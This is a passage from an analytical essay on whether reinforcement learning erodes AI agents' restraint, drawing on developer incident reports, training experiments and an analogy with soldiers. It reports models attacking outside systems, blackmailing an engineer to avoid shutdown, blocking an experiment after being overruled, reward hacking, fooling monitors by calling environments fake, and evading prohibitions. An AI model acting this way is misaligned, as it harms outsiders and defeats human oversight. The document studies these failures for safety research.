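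Anthropic's earlier assessments were also uneven. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February, reported that Opus 4.6 showed misaligned behavior at about the same overall rate as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but sometimes took risky actions without asking the user. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described that much more capable model as the best-aligned Anthropic had trained, by essentially all available measures. The later Mythos 5 had the worst results in the table.

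The Mythos Preview card describes the model's rare failures as very concerning, even though there were fewer of them, because a very capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. A model that breaks rules half as often but does four times as much harm each time does twice as much harm overall. The percentages in the table count runs, so they can hold steady or fall while total harm grows.

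It's also hard to say what these tests measure, because the models often suspected, correctly, that they were in one. In every run with severe harm, the model had first written that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as simulated, but in about a quarter of its harmful runs it accepted that the computers were real and decided that the people were bots.

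Mythos 5 gave the same excuse on the real internet, where it was false, so the newer models may not behave better on a real network even if they find fewer signs of a simulation there. In other tests, the usual worry is that a model will behave better if it suspects it is being tested. Suspicion can evidently shift the results in either direction, so no fixed adjustment to the scores would correct for it. The auditor also pressed the models to misbehave, and Anthropic does not know how often customers' tasks resemble these. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is large enough to be meaningful despite these doubts, but the two-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small.

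The table also doesn't show why the models differ, because each release changes the tasks, the rewards, the safety training and much else at once. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without some of the training meant to teach it when to stop, and now thinks that leaving it out was a mistake. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking learned in faulty training tasks explains most of the difference between models in the sandbox test, but has not confirmed this.

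### Biased reasoning during training

Comparing a model with itself at successive stages of training avoids some of these problems. Anthropic used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to search the reinforcement learning records of five models. The classifier looked for attempts in which the model recognised a constraint, argued for bypassing it and then violated it.

| Model | Share of attempts early in training | Share late in training | Change in percentage points |
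|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 2.1% | −2.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 2.0% | −1.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.6% | −0.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0 |

The rate fell in two models and barely changed in the other three. Most of these lapses were mild. In Mythos 5, the most common type (42%) was reasoning that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. If reinforcement learning in general taught models to talk themselves out of rules, we would expect the rates to rise.

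By Price's equation, a flat rate means that biased reasoning neither helped nor hurt much on balance. Some tasks could still have rewarded it while safety training pushed it back down. The classifier also relies on what the model wrote, so it can miss cases where a model breaks a rule without writing down an argument for it.

A separate test gave models 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and scored them from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. During training, Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 to 1.7, and Mythos 5.1's fell from 1.9 to 1.6. Most of the older models scored between 4.5 and 5.9 at release, and Mythos 5 scored about 4.

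Biased reasoning can't be the whole cause of the Mythos 5 incident, because Opus 4.6 reasoned with more bias on this test yet did severe harm in only 21% of the hacking runs, against 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause. One clue comes from computer-use tasks in which a flaw sometimes made the proper solution unavailable. Mythos 5 would guess passwords or make up data and excuse it by saying the website was only a mock-up. Early in training it did so in 0.65% of such tasks, several times the rate in any other model that Anthropic checked. By the end the rate was 0.14%, still higher than in most of the others. Mythos 5 later used the same excuse on the real internet, but the excuse became less common during training, so the model did not obviously learn it from reward.

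Probing by OpenAI's model increased during training, but biased reasoning by Anthropic's models did not. These findings may be compatible, since OpenAI counted actions outside the task's bounds in a training run it had reason to suspect, while Anthropic counted a style of reasoning across models with very different records. Applying each company's measure to the other's models would help compare the results, but neither company has published such a test.

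The closest these reports come to a controlled comparison is a test of an altered copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking. Anthropic put this copy and the eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, with a task that no agent could complete honestly. The altered copy attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did so in any run.

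That result favours the view that how much restraint survives depends on incentives. The ordinary and altered versions shared most of their training, and the steps of the attack were deliberately easy, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain it. But the result comes from one altered model, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. Anthropic also encouraged reward hacking far more than a developer would by accident. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to attacks on outsiders, but not how much accidental reward that would take.

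### Developers as their own judges

Both companies published facts that embarrass them, which is a reason to take their reports seriously. But each company chose what to count, and both had misread the early evidence. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using the message board and probing the network. The staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed.

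Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic's existing monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed. The argument that nothing was real had kept the monitor from flagging many of those actions. Any trend measured with this kind of monitor could therefore improve because models argue better, even if their actions don't improve.

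Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, also missed one of the four incidents. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Outsiders have had much less evidence to examine. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That is considerably more access than METR had at OpenAI.

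## Training that developers use to keep judgment in capable models

In one fictional test, Claude Opus 4 managed a company's email and learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, depending on the version of the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models have not blackmailed anyone in this test since Haiku 4.5. Some later models still attacked real systems, as the previous section described, so restraint in this test did not guarantee restraint elsewhere.

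Anthropic considered two explanations for the blackmail: later training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or it had failed to suppress something the model picked up in pretraining. Anthropic now favors the second. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct used conversations without tools, and Kumar and colleagues suspected the same of the browser agents they tested. If Anthropic's explanation is right, training for action did not erode restraint in this case, because the model had never learned to apply it as an agent.

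### Giving reasons as well as examples

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first wrote scenarios like those in the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. For a second set of transcripts, they instructed the model that wrote the responses to think about rules and honesty, then deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets but explained its choices more often in the second.

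In a third set, a user asked for advice on a situation in which breaking a rule would help, and the assistant gave a careful answer. The AI never faced a dilemma itself. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning material | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
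| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

As a final step, Claude had rewritten the responses in the advice set to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

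Training on the advice set also led to better results on a broader automated audit than training on near-copies of the test, which mostly improved the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. A developer who trains on the test can therefore leave a problem unfixed and lose the ability to detect it.

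Kutasov and colleagues also tried training at an earlier stage, between pretraining and the first training on conversations. They gave a base model documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, none written to be about blackmail. The model trained this way had a blackmail rate of 19%, compared with 65% for a copy that skipped this stage.

OpenAI had less success with a similar idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, and another on documents about AIs choosing badly. A third copy got neither. They then trained all three on reasoning, mainly maths and coding, with no safety training. On tests of agents, which included secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks, the three did not differ significantly on average.

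The results do not contradict each other, because both the documents and the later training differed from Anthropic's. But the copy with the good examples did better on OpenAI's version of the blackmail test. Blackmail may be easier to reduce than cheating on a coding task. If so, the fall from 65% to 19% is weak evidence about the kind of restraint agents need at work.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for new failures. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project's leader had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 5 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team what they had done. This failure of restraint has a moral motive, so teaching a model ethics might encourage it. But GPT-5.5 did the same in 7 runs,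 so the behavior is not unique to Anthropic's training.

### Whether the lessons survive rewards for breaking them

Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the gains lasted through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents, then trained all four further on tasks about avoiding harm. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better throughout.

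That is a mild test, since the reward favoured restraint throughout. A harder test would reward a lack of restraint, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage cheating.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger taught versions of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, a short constitution through documents, worked examples and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 updates, the share of such requests that received seriously harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82% for the original model, compared with 60% for the models taught the constitution. By 120 updates, the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts held their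 rate to 65%.

The lessons slowed the loss of restraint but did not prevent it. A version trained without the rule against harm lost restraint about as slowly, so the rule did not cause the delay.

The lessons also changed how the models misbehaved. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models that had learned the constitution first reasoned that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was a small weapon. The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept such a justification, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5.

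Models whose constitution gave reasons for its rules broke them about as readily here as models that had learned the rules alone. This is weaker evidence against teaching reasons than it looks, because the reason given was that the rules served American interests, which is an odd reason to refuse to help someone make a weapon.

### Rewarding an agent for stopping

If later rewards can overwrite earlier lessons, developers can put the lessons into the later training. Kutasov and colleagues tested a modest version of this by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in conversation. The requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the model improved slightly faster on tests of blackmail and sabotage than it did without the additions, and the difference was statistically significant.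 Perhaps the model learned that its limits still apply when tools are present.

Anthropic has since built tasks aimed more directly at agents. Its developers take an ordinary task, such as a programming job, and make it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The agent earns reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. This could teach an agent to give up too easily, so it also needs plenty of tasks it can solve by persisting.

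Anthropic released Mythos 5 without this training partly because it feared that side effect. It had trained one version of the model with early forms of these tasks and another without them, whose rewards also penalized unnecessary questions to the user. It released the second version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic no longer thinks the tasks contributed much to laziness.

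Anthropic later compared the released model with a copy that had trained on more of these tasks. Both had continued training from the same checkpoint, a version of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning. Anthropic tested them on the same 12 biased-reasoning scenarios as before, where lower scores are better.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
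| Released model | 4.1 | 4 |
| Copy with more alignment tasks | 2.8 | 2 |

The released model also improved on the checkpoint, so the tasks can account for only about 1.3 of the 2.4 points that the other copy gained. Even that figure is uncertain, because a penalty for asking questions discourages one form of restraint and could by itself have raised the released model's score. Anthropic had also chosen scenarios that provoked biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models, which may make a copy that wasn't used to select them look better by comparison.

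Still, this is the closest any developer has come to a controlled trial of restraint training in a frontier model, and the result is consistent with the effect of Shen's penalty in a small model. The comparison measured reasoning in simulations, and Anthropic has not published how often the two versions attacked outside systems.

OpenAI similarly plans to lower the reward in more of its reinforcement learning when a model detects unsafe behavior. It also plans to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. It has not yet reported results.

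### Removing tasks that reward cheating

A developer can also stop rewarding rule-breaking. Both companies try to find and fix training tasks that an agent can cheat on or cannot finish honestly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how hard this has been.

In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention one. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

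By spring, the company was producing training environments (families of tasks with the software that runs and scores them) faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for faults that ranged from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat, and put them back only after repair. Some faults remained, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

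To see what happens without such checks, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, used 80 real environments that Anthropic knew a model could cheat in to train the copy of Opus that later attacked a simulated Hugging Face. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in any of the simulations. Afterwards, it also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

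The altered model seemed well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving. Ordinary safety tests might therefore not show a developer that their cleaning had missed something important.

The experiment shows that a heavy concentration of bad tasks does harm, but not how much the April clean-up helped, because nobody trained a matching model on the environments from before it. Partial cleaning may only delay the loss of restraint, as having fewer conflict tasks did in Shen's agents.

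If developers delete every impossible task from training, the agent is never rewarded for stopping, but a customer will eventually give it a task with a missing file or a dead link. This is a good reason to keep some impossible tasks and use them to teach the agent when to stop.

### Permitting the shortcut during training

Some cheatable tasks will slip through, so developers also try to limit what a model learns from them. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique in which the training prompt openly asks for the unwanted behavior, for example by telling the model to hard-code the answers that a program's tests expect. When developers later leave that request out, the model shows the behavior less often.

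The usual explanation is that a model learns to disregard its instructions when it cheats against them, but not when they permit the cheating. In terms of stimulus control, permission becomes part of the cue for cheating.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without permission also became more willing to blackmail people and frame a colleague. Models trained with a prompt calling the cheating acceptable still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on tests of such wider misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no such benefit in the models they tested.

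Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance, by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find faults. The model came to agree and defended the view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models not trained on such documents. What a model says about good conduct after training may therefore not show whether the training worked.

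When a training instruction permits bad behavior, different instructions can later trigger it too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with an instruction in every example that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The finished model behaved well on general questions when it had no instruction, but gave harmful answers when it had a harmless one, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character helped bring back the character that the training had hidden.

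These experiments trained models by imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which seems to help. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, the model later gave misaligned answers with the original training prompt 21.6% of the time if another model had written the examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, prompts that only resembled the original had no effect. That is encouraging for Anthropic, which has used the technique in production training, but having a model write its own examples did not help every model the researchers tried.

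Two later papers try to make the cue more precise or at least more predictable. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a variant in which the hidden trait appeared less often than with the standard method in all 36 comparisons, although three of the differences could be due to chance. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt revives the trait more strongly when the model's internal activity is more similar to its activity under the training prompt. Developers might use this to look for dangerous prompts before customers encounter them.

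### Instructions added at deployment

A change that involved no training had a larger reported effect than any of these methods. Models at OpenAI broke into outside systems at less than 1% of the earlier rate when they ran with the coding agent's usual instructions and software, and the company reports a similar drop with ChatGPT's set-up. Both results are preliminary.

The figure is relative to the earlier rate. If 20% of runs had crossed the line before, fewer than 0.2% would afterwards, which could still be almost 20 runs in every 10,000.

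OpenAI changed the setup around the model but not its weights, so the model still tended to break into other systems when run with a plainer prompt. OpenAI's own researchers were running it that way in July. If training had restored the model's restraint, that restraint should have appeared under the plainer prompt too.

If a model shows restraint only in the right context, its restraint depends on details that a developer may not control. A reminder to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within three turns. Wording may matter too. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which is a factual claim. A model that is told this and then finds it can get online may conclude that the internet is fake.

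Instructions can also stop working if training has rewarded models for ignoring them. Shen's task-only agents were shown the cap and still exceeded it. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for breaking the constitution, and reminding the models of it afterward did not bring back their refusals. A good prompt is a useful layer of protection that takes little effort to add, but it relies on whatever restraint remains after training.

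### Does variety build restraint or reward seeking?

Anthropic's results suggest that more varied training in good conduct makes that conduct carry over to new situations. The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that variety favours reward seeking. Both could be true, because variety helps any strategy that works across all the training tasks. When those tasks reward respecting limits, an agent can do well either by respecting limits or by working out what the grader wants.

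Whether reward seeking or respect for limits ends up stronger might depend on their starting strengths and on how many training tasks are faulty. In the simplified case from the theory section, each successful update multiplies a strategy's strength by 1.1. If both strategies succeed on every task, they grow equally, and whichever started stronger keeps the same relative lead. But if 10 of 100 updates come from faulty tasks that reward only rule-breaking, reward seeking gains from all 100 and respect for limits from 90, so reward seeking grows 2.6 times as much. After 1,000 updates with the same share of faulty tasks, it has grown nearly 14,000 times as much.

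On this reasoning, variety in training tasks is dangerous mainly when some of the tasks are faulty, and early training in good conduct matters because it sets the starting point. But real training is far messier, and no one can directly measure how strong a strategy is in a model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also warns that once a model seeks reward, training in good conduct may only teach it how to satisfy the grader.

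Anthropic's tests can't rule this out, because a reward seeker would also refuse to blackmail anyone if it thought a grader would disapprove. The altered Opus model behaved well in tests that offered no reward for misbehaving.

To separate the two effects, researchers could train many copies of one model for the same number of updates, some on five kinds of task and others on fifty. Within each group, they would vary whether a copy gets tasks that reward stopping at a limit, and whether all of its tasks are sound or a fixed share are faulty. Each combination would need several copies, because Soubki and colleagues found that identical training can produce different behavior.

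The test would use the method of Højmark and colleagues. Invented documents would convince each copy that its grader rewards crossing a certain limit, even though its developers want it to stay within that limit. If varied training builds restraint, copies trained on fifty kinds of task should stay within the limit more often than copies trained on five. They should cross it more often if varied training builds reward seeking instead, even if they score better on every ordinary safety test.

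## How far the comparison between soldiers and AI agents holds

Results about soldiers support conclusions about AI agents, or the reverse, only if the two kinds of training work in similar ways. Writers who have compared soldiers with AI have often focused on something other than training.

### Obedience, animals and shared structure

The closest comparison concerns unlawful orders. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders Seal Team Six, a navy special forces unit, to assassinate a political rival. Human members would have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of prosecution would give them a strong reason to do so. An AI agent trained only to be loyal, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call an "AI henchman", has no innate fear of punishment and might carry out the order. They want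 the government to prove that its AI agents follow the law before it deploys them.

Some military writers compare AI with animals instead. *War Elephants* (2024) looks for lessons about trustworthy AI in armies' long experience with horses and dogs. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) suggests that troops could come to treat a robot that follows the platoon sergeant like a military working dog. It also recommends giving commanders realistic practice with machines so that they learn what the machines can't do.

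A recruit on a rifle range and a model in reinforcement learning both practise acting on a cue, get quick feedback and become more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This similarity is enough to suggest experiments, but it can't show that both learners respond alike. Once researchers have run the experiment on AI models, they can judge the claim about AI from those results without relying on evidence from soldiers.

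### Practice cases that call for restraint

The share of figures a shooter should spare is not comparable to the share of tasks in which an agent's rules conflict with its reward. Wilson and colleagues' volunteers shot more friends when friends were rare, while Shen's agents broke more rules when conflict tasks were common. The results differ because shooting a friend counted as a mistake, whereas exceeding the cap earned Shen's task-only agents extra reward.

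The formula for the best criterion implies that if shooting a bystander carries no penalty, the best policy is to shoot at everything, however many bystanders there are. Shen's later results fit this. The last versions of the agents tested all committed profitable violations in 96 to 98% of attempts under a low cap, whether conflict tasks made up 25%, about 50% or 100% of their training tasks. If recruits respond the same way, adding silhouettes that hold phones will do little good while the instructor still counts only hits.

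Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is a better match for the shooting games, because following a wrong suggestion earned no reward. Some copies of the model still learned to follow wrong suggestions when most suggestions in training were right. This is independent evidence, from one small model, that training with too few cases that call for holding back can weaken an AI model's restraint.

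However, the volunteers adjusted to new odds within half an hour. Soubki and colleagues tested their models after training had ended, so the models still behaved according to the odds they were trained on. The idea that soldiers in a village still act on the odds they learned at a firing range remains a hypothesis.

### Deductions for wrongful action

The evidence on penalties is stronger for AI agents than for humans. Shen compared copies of one model trained with and without a penalty, while most of the shooting games kept their deductions fixed. The AI evidence is therefore enough to support the claim that a well-placed penalty can preserve an agent's restraint. It is plausible that such a penalty would do the same for soldiers, but this is largely untested.

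Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that a penalty can make a violation less attractive to an agent but can't remove it from the options the agent weighs, so a large enough gain will outweigh the penalty. They compare the penalty to a speeding fine, which a driver in enough of a hurry may choose to pay.

Trainers also cannot deduct reward for violations that they and their software miss. An agent that obeys only when it would get caught therefore loses no more reward than one that always obeys. It gets more reward when the honest route fails and nobody would notice a violation. Baum and colleagues give the example of an email agent that could rescue a stalled deal by forwarding a confidential message.

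Some models behave differently when they think they are being tested or monitored. In one version of the blackmail test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to judge first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that it was, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. The Claude model that Anthropic deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat on hid its cheating in 4% of runs, and in 19% when it was told that a classifier would review its work. People hide violations too, as the Australian soldiers did when they planted weapons beside bodies.

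Shen's results can't refute this argument, because the software logged every violation and an agent that obeyed only when watched would have scored just as well. But the argument is about what reward favours, and a model may learn firmer obedience than the reward required. Baum and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that no test of behaviour could confirm it, since a model that obeys when it seems unobserved may have detected the test. That standard seems too strict in practice, since armies also have to decide which soldiers to trust without seeing how they behave when nobody is watching.

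Their own remedy is to remove the forbidden option, for instance by withholding access. This is easier with agents than with soldiers, since a rifleman on patrol needs his rifle, but an agent rarely needs a route into other companies' computers. Withholding access is still hard, though. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages.

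### Scores and permission

Either a firing rate or a task score can rise while restraint falls. This is true of each measure separately, so it doesn't depend on the analogy between soldiers and AI agents. Shen's agents demonstrate it for AI. Under the high cap, task-only training raised the share of attempts that completed all the work from 62.5% to 97.9%. A developer who tested only those tasks would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of restraint.

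Grossman's claim that soldiers learn to fire only under authority has a closer counterpart in Shen's tests of changing permission. In one test, the reply approving the work also changed the rules for checking and approving it, so the agent had to redo both steps before publishing. The agent trained with a penalty completed the task safely in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 27.1% for the agent trained only on the task. Training can therefore make an agent's actions depend more on permission, though far from perfectly. It is still a hypothesis that training does the same for soldiers.

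An agent that did only what it was permitted to do could still cause harm, because the people in charge can authorise harm, as officers did at My Lai. The owners in Shen's tasks never authorised anything harmful, so an agent could pass every test and still be what O'Keefe et al. (2025) call a henchman, loyal to its principal and willing to break the law when it expects to get away with it.

### Where soldiers and agents differ

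Recruits arrive with some reluctance to kill. Sharkey (2012) writes that weapons used from a distance get around both the fear of being killed and the resistance to killing. The army did not have to teach recruits this resistance, whereas a model's refusals come largely from training.

The length of that earlier training may matter. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent, where only the copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. The more socialization the agents have had, the harder it is for later task-only training to reverse its effects. But violations can begin before the agents' general disposition changes, and limited memory weakens the protection. The experiments used small neural networks, so this is only a hint that a soldier's long upbringing protects him in a way that a developer could imitate.

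Models also practise far more than people. Suppose each attempt multiplies the odds of acting without checking by 1.001, and a learner starts by skipping the check 10% of the time. After 500 attempts it skips the check about 15% of the time, and after 10,000 more than 99.9%. A short experiment on people could easily miss the rise from 10% to 15%. The students who got faster at the shooting game without making more false alarms are therefore weak evidence that AI agents will keep their restraint through much longer training. Nor can we predict how soldiers will behave from the near-total loss of restraint in Shen's agents.

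It is less clear whether soldiers and AI agents differ in how far a lost limit carries over to other settings. Police and criminal records give little sign that learning to shoot makes people violent elsewhere. One of Shen's agents, trained only on tasks with resource limits, later left forbidden answers in the data for a prediction task, whereas the untrained agent had removed them. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, by contrast, reports that two large open models that learned to cheat on coding tasks showed essentially no bad behavior in tests without a clear or guessable reward. Perhaps carry-over depends on whether the new setting also seems to reward the violation, and civilian life seldom rewards shooting.

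Comradeship, law and guilt influence soldiers but may have no equivalent in a model. They don't always encourage restraint, since loyalty to a patrol gave some young Australian soldiers a reason to kill. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and controls his anger. He expects machines to follow the law of war better than people do. The surveys from Iraq support his point about anger. But he assumes that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people programmed, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being programmed to do so.

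An article in War on the Rocks discusses whether a drone could one day do what Hugh Thompson did at My Lai. The drone would have to recognise a crime by its own side and try to stop it. METR (2026) found no agent in the Hugging Face attack that alerted a human.

Baum and colleagues report that about 95% of the agents in that incident were copies of one model, and copies share their faults. If ten guards each have a 10% chance of joining in a crime and decide independently, all ten will join once in ten billion occasions. If ten copies share a flaw that one situation in ten triggers, all ten will join one time in ten. The average number of offenders is one in both cases, but when the copies offend, none of them is left to object. The true contrast is smaller, because soldiers influence one another and copies of a model can act differently by chance or because of what they have just read.

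However, some causes are easier to establish in models than in soldiers, even though models are much newer, because researchers can rerun copies of a model and search the records of many attempts. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from just before it published a malicious package and change what it saw. Nobody can rerun the morning of the massacre with Calley's company. OpenAI also searched the records of millions of attempts for earlier signs of trouble.

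### Haste and persistence

Training for fast, capable action can produce two different failures. One is haste, which means acting before looking properly, as when an officer shoots a man before seeing that he is holding a phone. The other is persistence, which means carrying on after the permitted options have run out, often while fully aware of the rule.

There is good evidence that haste harms human decisions. In Correll and colleagues' game, civilians with less time were much worse at telling guns from phones. The evidence for AI models is weaker, since shortening a model's reasoning made it less safe under some methods and safer under others.

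A deadline can also weaken restraint without causing haste. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2's median peak on an escalation scale was 175 (nuclear posturing) in games without an explicit deadline and 900 (beyond a threat of all-out nuclear attack) in games with one. Claude Sonnet 4's median peak was around 850 in both.

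The deadline limited the number of turns, but the models still went through the same stages of reasoning before each move, so GPT-5.2 did not have to decide in a hurry. A more likely explanation is that restraint had worse consequences once losing was final. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the crisis scenarios they came with, so the scenarios could also be the cause.

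OpenAI's models rarely gave up on a task, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the forbidden message board. Baum and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schmotz and colleagues gave ten commercial agents ordinary tasks that required a prohibited operation, and told each agent to continue whenever it stopped. All ten tried to evade the monitor that enforced the prohibition, and nine succeeded at least once. Evasion generally increased with reasoning effort.

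More violations over a longer run don't prove that restraint weakened during it. An agent with a constant 0.1% chance of committing a violation at each step has a 1% chance of committing at least one in ten steps and a 63% chance in 1,000. The momentum that Anthropic found in its re-runs suggests that the chance per step can also rise during a run.

So only the AI evidence supports a link between persistence and rule-breaking. Training may make soldiers persistent in the same way, but the shooting games can't test this hypothesis because each decision lasts only seconds. The nearest human evidence comes from the soldiers in Iraq who said that members of their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

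The two failures need different remedies. More time helps an officer who can't see a suspect's hands. An agent with an impossible task may use that time to find a forbidden workaround, so it needs a permitted way to stop. Baum and colleagues use "goal pressure" to mean how strongly training rewards success compared with stopping or handing the decision back, and they expect lower pressure to make violations rarer.
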